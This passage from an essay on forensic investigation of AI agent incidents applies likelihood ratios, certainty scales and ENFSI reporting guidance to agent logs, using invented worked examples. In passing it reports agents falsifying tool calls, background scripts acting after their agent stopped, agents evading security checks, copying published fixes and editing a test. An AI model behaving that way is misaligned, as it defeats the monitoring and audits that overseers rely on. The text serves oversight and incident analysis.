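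The Cruise case applies fairly directly to language-model agents. A harness or monitoring program may reduce a long stretch of activity to a label such as "task completed" or "access denied", and the label can be wrong even when the underlying record is accurate. The EU's AI Act lets companies decide how much of a run to keep. If a company keeps only the labels, an investigator can't check them against the underlying record the way Exponent did with the camera footage.

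Agents pose a problem much like Autopilot's late handovers. A background script can keep acting after its agent has stopped, as may have happened in the Hugging Face incident, and a count limited to the agent's running time would miss those actions. Extending the count by a fixed period is a poor remedy, because a script can wait for days. It is better to trace each process back to whatever started it.

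*Benavides* applies less well to commercial language models. They run on the provider's servers, so a victim's expert normally has no equivalent of the damaged car to examine. The closest substitute is a computer that the agent used or attacked, such as the outside sandbox in the Hugging Face case, if its logs survive.

Horizon may be the most useful warning for people accused on the basis of an AI company's logs. An employee accused of changing a key while OpenAI's audit logs were silently losing events would have struggled to prove that the log was incomplete, especially without knowing that other customers had the same gap. The 555 subpostmasters could compare their cases and jointly request Fujitsu's error records. Users of AI services seldom know who else a fault has affected, so they rely more on providers to publish known logging faults, with the dates and types of record affected.

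## Weighing the evidence and stating a conclusion

The Post Office considered how well a shortfall fitted theft, but it also needed to consider how often honest branches had shortfalls. Forensic scientists make this comparison with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. A ratio of 8 means the evidence is eight times as probable under the first explanation, while a ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help to choose between them.

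In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends likelihood ratios for every forensic discipline (ENFSI, 2024). One member had used them throughout its work since 2010, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015).

### A worked example

Suppose an agent fixed a bug that already had a correct fix online, and an investigator wants to know whether the agent copied that fix or worked it out. (The figures in this example are invented.) In comparable runs, agents copied 10% of the time. This is the prior, the probability of copying before the investigator looks at the evidence from this run. As odds, it is 1 to 9.

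The run took only three tool calls. If 40% of copying runs and 5% of honest runs are that short, the likelihood ratio is 40/5, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, or a probability of 47%.

The log also contains a web search for the task's name. An honest agent might search for the name to find documentation, so suppose that 60% of the short copying runs and 4% of the short honest runs contain such a search. The ratio is 15, the odds rise to 120 to 9, and the probability of copying is 93%. The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 runs:

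| Runs that remain | Copied | Honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 9,000 | | 10% |
| Very short runs | 400 | 450 | 8 | 47% |
| Very short runs with the search | 240 | 18 | 15 | 93% |

An investigator who accused the agent in all 258 remaining runs would be wrong in 18 of them. Checking which pages the agent opened would give much better evidence than either clue.

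The table shows a 47% chance that the agent copied, although only 5% of honest runs are this short. Inferring a 95% chance from that 5% confuses the probability of the evidence given an explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. ENFSI calls this mistake transposing the conditional.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. If agents copied in only 1% of comparable runs, the same two clues would give a 55% probability of copying. ENFSI has forensic practitioners report only the ratio and leave the probability of guilt to the court. An AI incident usually has no court, so the investigator often has to supply the prior too. It is best to state the prior, its source and the ratio separately, so that readers can redo the calculation with a different prior.

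### Choosing the rival explanation

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, and both may be wrong. An agent that had memorised the fix during training would also finish quickly, so a short run does little to distinguish memorisation from copying. The web search is more useful for this, because an agent that already knew the answer had less reason to look for it.

ENFSI warns against choosing an alternative explanation just because it makes the likelihood ratio large. Suppose that, in the invented run where a test's expected date changed, the transcript shows the agent editing the file. This is overwhelming evidence against the explanation that the agent never touched the file. But the serious alternative to cheating is that the agent believed the old date was a mistake, and the edit alone hardly distinguishes between the two.

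The amount of evidence matters as well as its type. ENFSI gives the example of two rare fibres on a victim that match a suspect's jacket. If the alleged contact should have left many fibres, a report that mentions only the match could be misleading. Similarly, an agent that spent an hour trying to break into a server would probably leave hundreds of failed connections. If the server's log is complete and contains only two, they may be evidence against a break-in attempt, even though they are consistent with one.

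ENFSI also wants practitioners to estimate these probabilities before they examine the evidence, at least to within a factor of ten. If they already know the results, a colleague who doesn't can make the estimates. Either precaution makes it harder for an examiner who has found two failed connections to decide that two was the number to expect. In *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025), the forensic scientist Eoghan Casey tells students that examiners observe an event's results, not the event itself, and should weigh those results under competing hypotheses.

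### Records that share a source

Multiplying 8 by 15 was correct in the copying example because the second ratio came only from short runs. The general rule is:

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B in cases where A is present

Now suppose that the harness produces a daily activity report from its transcripts, and that an AI reader summarises this transcript. Both the report and the summary mention the web search, but they would do so whether or not the agent copied, because the search is in the transcript. Each therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability is still 93%. An investigator who treated them as new evidence might calculate 8 × 15 × 15 × 15, or 27,000, and wrongly put the probability that the agent copied above 99.9%.

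Partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose an AI reader flags 80% of copying runs and 10% of honest ones, a ratio of 8. A second reader uses the same model and also flags the run. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 64 and the probability of copying would be 88%. But the same things may mislead both readers. Among runs that the first reader has flagged, the second might flag 90% of the copying runs and 70% of the honest ones. The second flag then has a ratio of only 1.3 and raises the probability from 47% to 53%.

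The investigator can avoid this mistake by treating the two flags as a single finding. Using runs that people have labelled, they can measure how often both readers flag a copying run and how often both flag an honest one. The ratio of those two rates already accounts for the overlap.

### Inferring something from finding nothing

ENFSI counts the lack of a result as a finding, and investigators can weigh it like any other. Its value depends on how likely the search was to succeed.

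Suppose two people read 30 randomly chosen transcripts and find no copying. If agents had copied in 10% of all runs, the chance that none of the 30 transcripts contained copying would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 95% confidence, the investigator can rule out rates above roughly 10%, but not a rate of 5%. If the readers notice only half of the cases, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

A small sample can easily miss something important. In the Hugging Face investigation, at least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. A random sample of 30 would have included none of those transcripts about 10% of the time, and readers who recognised only half of them would have found nothing about a third of the time. On their first visit to OpenAI, the researchers from METR and Redwood checked random samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for several kinds of behaviour, including deception.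 Samples of that size can show that a behaviour is common but are far too small to show that it is rare.

Sometimes the question is whether one particular hidden act occurred. If *p* is the prior probability of the act and *d* is the chance that the search would have found it, the probability after a clean search is:

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

If an action has a prior probability of 20% and a 70% chance of being detected if it happened, then failing to detect it lowers the probability that it happened to 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%. This assumes that people have checked and dismissed any false alarms.

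| Chance that the search would find the act | Prior of 20% falls to | Prior of 50% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5% |
| 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% |

A report could truthfully describe each of these searches as "we looked and found nothing", but that result nearly settles the question for the search with 95% detection and barely changes the probability for the one with 20%.

Gaps in the records also lower the chance of detection. If the logs contain 90% of the relevant activity, a 70% chance of detection becomes 63%, and a search that finds nothing lowers a 20% prior to 8.5% instead of 7%. A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. An independent search with a 70% chance of detection would reduce the 7% to about 2%, but the same model with the same instructions may repeat its mistakes. METR's argument from missing intermediate cases also depends on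 an unknown chance of detection.

People also have to read the search results. METR disclosed that it had little time to read the analysis from three of its 12 final searches, including the one for agents that evaded security checks. It was right to disclose this, because a search can't be counted as finding no problems if no one has read its results.

Failing to find evidence of an event is some evidence that it did not happen, unless the search had no chance of success. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) repeats, is therefore too strong.

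### Ways of wording confidence

Casey's 2002 paper discusses a line from a web server's log that recorded an attack. The line didn't give a time zone, and the server's clock could have been wrong. The attacker could have connected through another computer or forged the entry, and the status code didn't show whether the attacker's command had worked. Casey saw no clear way to combine these uncertainties into a number, so he proposed a seven-level scale of certainty.

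| Level | State of the evidence | Casey's wording | Possible example with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Incorrect | A model's claim to have run code when it had no tools |
| C1 | Highly questionable | Highly uncertain | The falsified output "SPOOFTEST" |
| C2 | One source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain | A transcript in the agent's own workspace |
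| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but insufficient or inconsistent | Possible | METR's and OpenAI's different counts of Hugging Face credentials |
| C4 | Protected, or several independent sources agree | Probable | The end of the attack on 13 July, in two companies' logs |
| C5 | Independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain | Matching logs from two organisations, with hashes held by outsiders |
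| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain | None, and Casey thought it inconceivable in 2002 |

The scale is easy to use, but Casey applies it to data and not to conclusions, since people can draw false conclusions from reliable data. In a harassment case he describes, a computer failed to record the main suspect's logout, so a login record at level C3 made him appear to have been logged in for more than five days, including when one of the acts took place. A second log showed that none of his programs had been running at the time, and it implicated someone else.

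ENFSI suggests wording for how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another: "weak support" for likelihood ratios between 2 and 10, "moderate" up to 100, "moderately strong" up to 1,000, "strong" up to 10,000, "very strong" up to a million, and "extremely strong" above that. The practitioner must calculate the ratio before choosing the words, and the report must give the ratio's order of magnitude. ENFSI acknowledges that the boundaries are arbitrary, since 999 and 1,001 are practically the same.

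Readers can mistake strong support for a high probability. If an agent breaks into a real company in one run in 100,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that a particular run included a break-in to only about 1%. Readers can also mistake "weak support" for one explanation as support for its rival, so ENFSI wants the report to name the rival explanation.

Incident reports in 2026 have mostly used ordinary language. METR writes that it "cannot rule out" that agents edited the message board, that another model took part in the attack, or that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis. These possibilities may have very different probabilities, but on its own the phrase could mean one chance in three or one in a million. METR's explanations are more useful because they separate what it considers unlikely from what it might have missed.

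These forms of wording serve different purposes, so a report can use them together. In the copying example, the transcript might be at level C4 because the harness stored it out of the agent's reach. The short run and the web search support copying over honest work moderately strongly, with a ratio of about 120. In plain language, the agent probably copied the fix, though it may have been looking for documentation.

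### Whether numerical ratios are too precise

In a real investigation, the percentages behind a ratio are often guesses, and a ratio of 120 looks much more exact than the guesses that produced it. Casey, for example, measured the clocks of 355 university computers, left out five that were more than a year slow, and calculated with 95% confidence that the others were accurate to within about 13 hours. He then called the result highly suspect, partly because he had excluded the inconvenient values and partly because computers involved in crimes might be different. Some specialists in digital forensics would abandon such calculations and only describe where the uncertainty lies. METR likewise merged two of its message categories "to avoid false precision".

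But an investigator who uses words instead of numbers still has to guess. Writing that an agent "probably" copied a fix involves a judgment about how often honest agents leave the same traces, and readers can't see or dispute that judgment. ENFSI lets practitioners estimate probabilities from experience, provided they express the estimates as numbers and disclose the basis for them. It also recommends testing how much the ratio changes under other estimates. If a practitioner knows too little to assign a ratio, ENFSI advises reporting the findings without evaluating their strength.

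Suppose the investigator in the copying example thinks that 3% to 10% of honest runs are very short, and that 1% to 20% of those short runs contain the web search. The ratio could then be anywhere from 12 to 800, and the probability of copying from 57% to 99%. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* includes a model sentence for this situation, in which the findings provide "between 10 to 100 times more support" for one hypothesis than for another.

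Most of the uncertainty in the range comes from not knowing how often honest agents search for a task's name, so that is the next thing to measure. Labelling a few hundred short honest runs and counting the searches would narrow the range considerably. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing any pattern in the logs with a baseline, and this count would provide one.

The objection is right about single figures that nobody has measured. Giving a range avoids most of the problem, and if the range includes 1, readers can see that the evidence may not favour either explanation. Which form of ratio non-specialists understand best is less clear, so it seems sensible to also explain the range in a plain sentence.

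### What a report should contain

Suppose a company runs an agent on 1,400 coding tasks and hires a reviewer to find out whether the agent copies published answers. The reviewer's draft concludes, "Our review confirmed that the agent does not copy published answers." The table lists what the report should state, with details from this example.

| Item | In the invented review |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent open a published answer in these runs, and how often? |
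| Sources and who selected them | Harness transcripts of completed runs, selected by the company |
| Completeness | 1,200 of 1,400 runs, because the other 200 crashed or ran out of time |
| Integrity | The harness stored the transcripts out of the agent's reach, but no outsider held a hash of them |
| Search error rates | An AI reader found 14 of 20 planted cases and raised nine false alarms |
| Rival explanations tested | A blocked network could have prevented copying, but the agent opened other websites; the reviewer did not test for memorised answers |
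| What people read | The nine flagged transcripts and 30 others chosen at random |
| Redactions | The company removed the system prompts |
| What would change the conclusion | A published answer in the network logs, or copying in the 200 missing runs |

The question comes first because it determines how much the other items matter. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a score reflects an agent's ability, whether that ability carries over to real use, and whether the agent did anything dangerous. The 200 missing runs are a serious problem for the last check, since a dangerous act may have caused a crash.

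If different results come from different sets of records, the investigator should state which set each result came from. METR marks the results that it obtained from its earlier, smaller set of transcripts and could not repeat with the full set. Quotations from agents also need care. Dubois and colleagues recommend using examples to illustrate a finding and basing the finding itself on the whole set of logs. ENFSI wants every report to include a warning that new background information may require a new assessment. That assessment is easier if the investigator has already listed what would change the conclusion.

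The draft conclusion goes well beyond the evidence in the table. The evidence supports this version: "We searched 1,200 completed runs and found no case in which the agent opened a published answer. The same search method found 14 of 20 planted cases."

The reviewer could add an upper limit on the rate of copying. If the search caught everything, finding no cases in 1,200 runs would limit the rate to about 0.25%. But the search found only 14 of 20 planted cases, so its true detection rate could be as low as 46%, which raises the limit to about 0.5%. This limit applies only to the completed runs, and only if real copying is as easy to find as the planted cases. If the agent copied in all 200 missing runs, the rate across the 1,400 tasks would be 14%.
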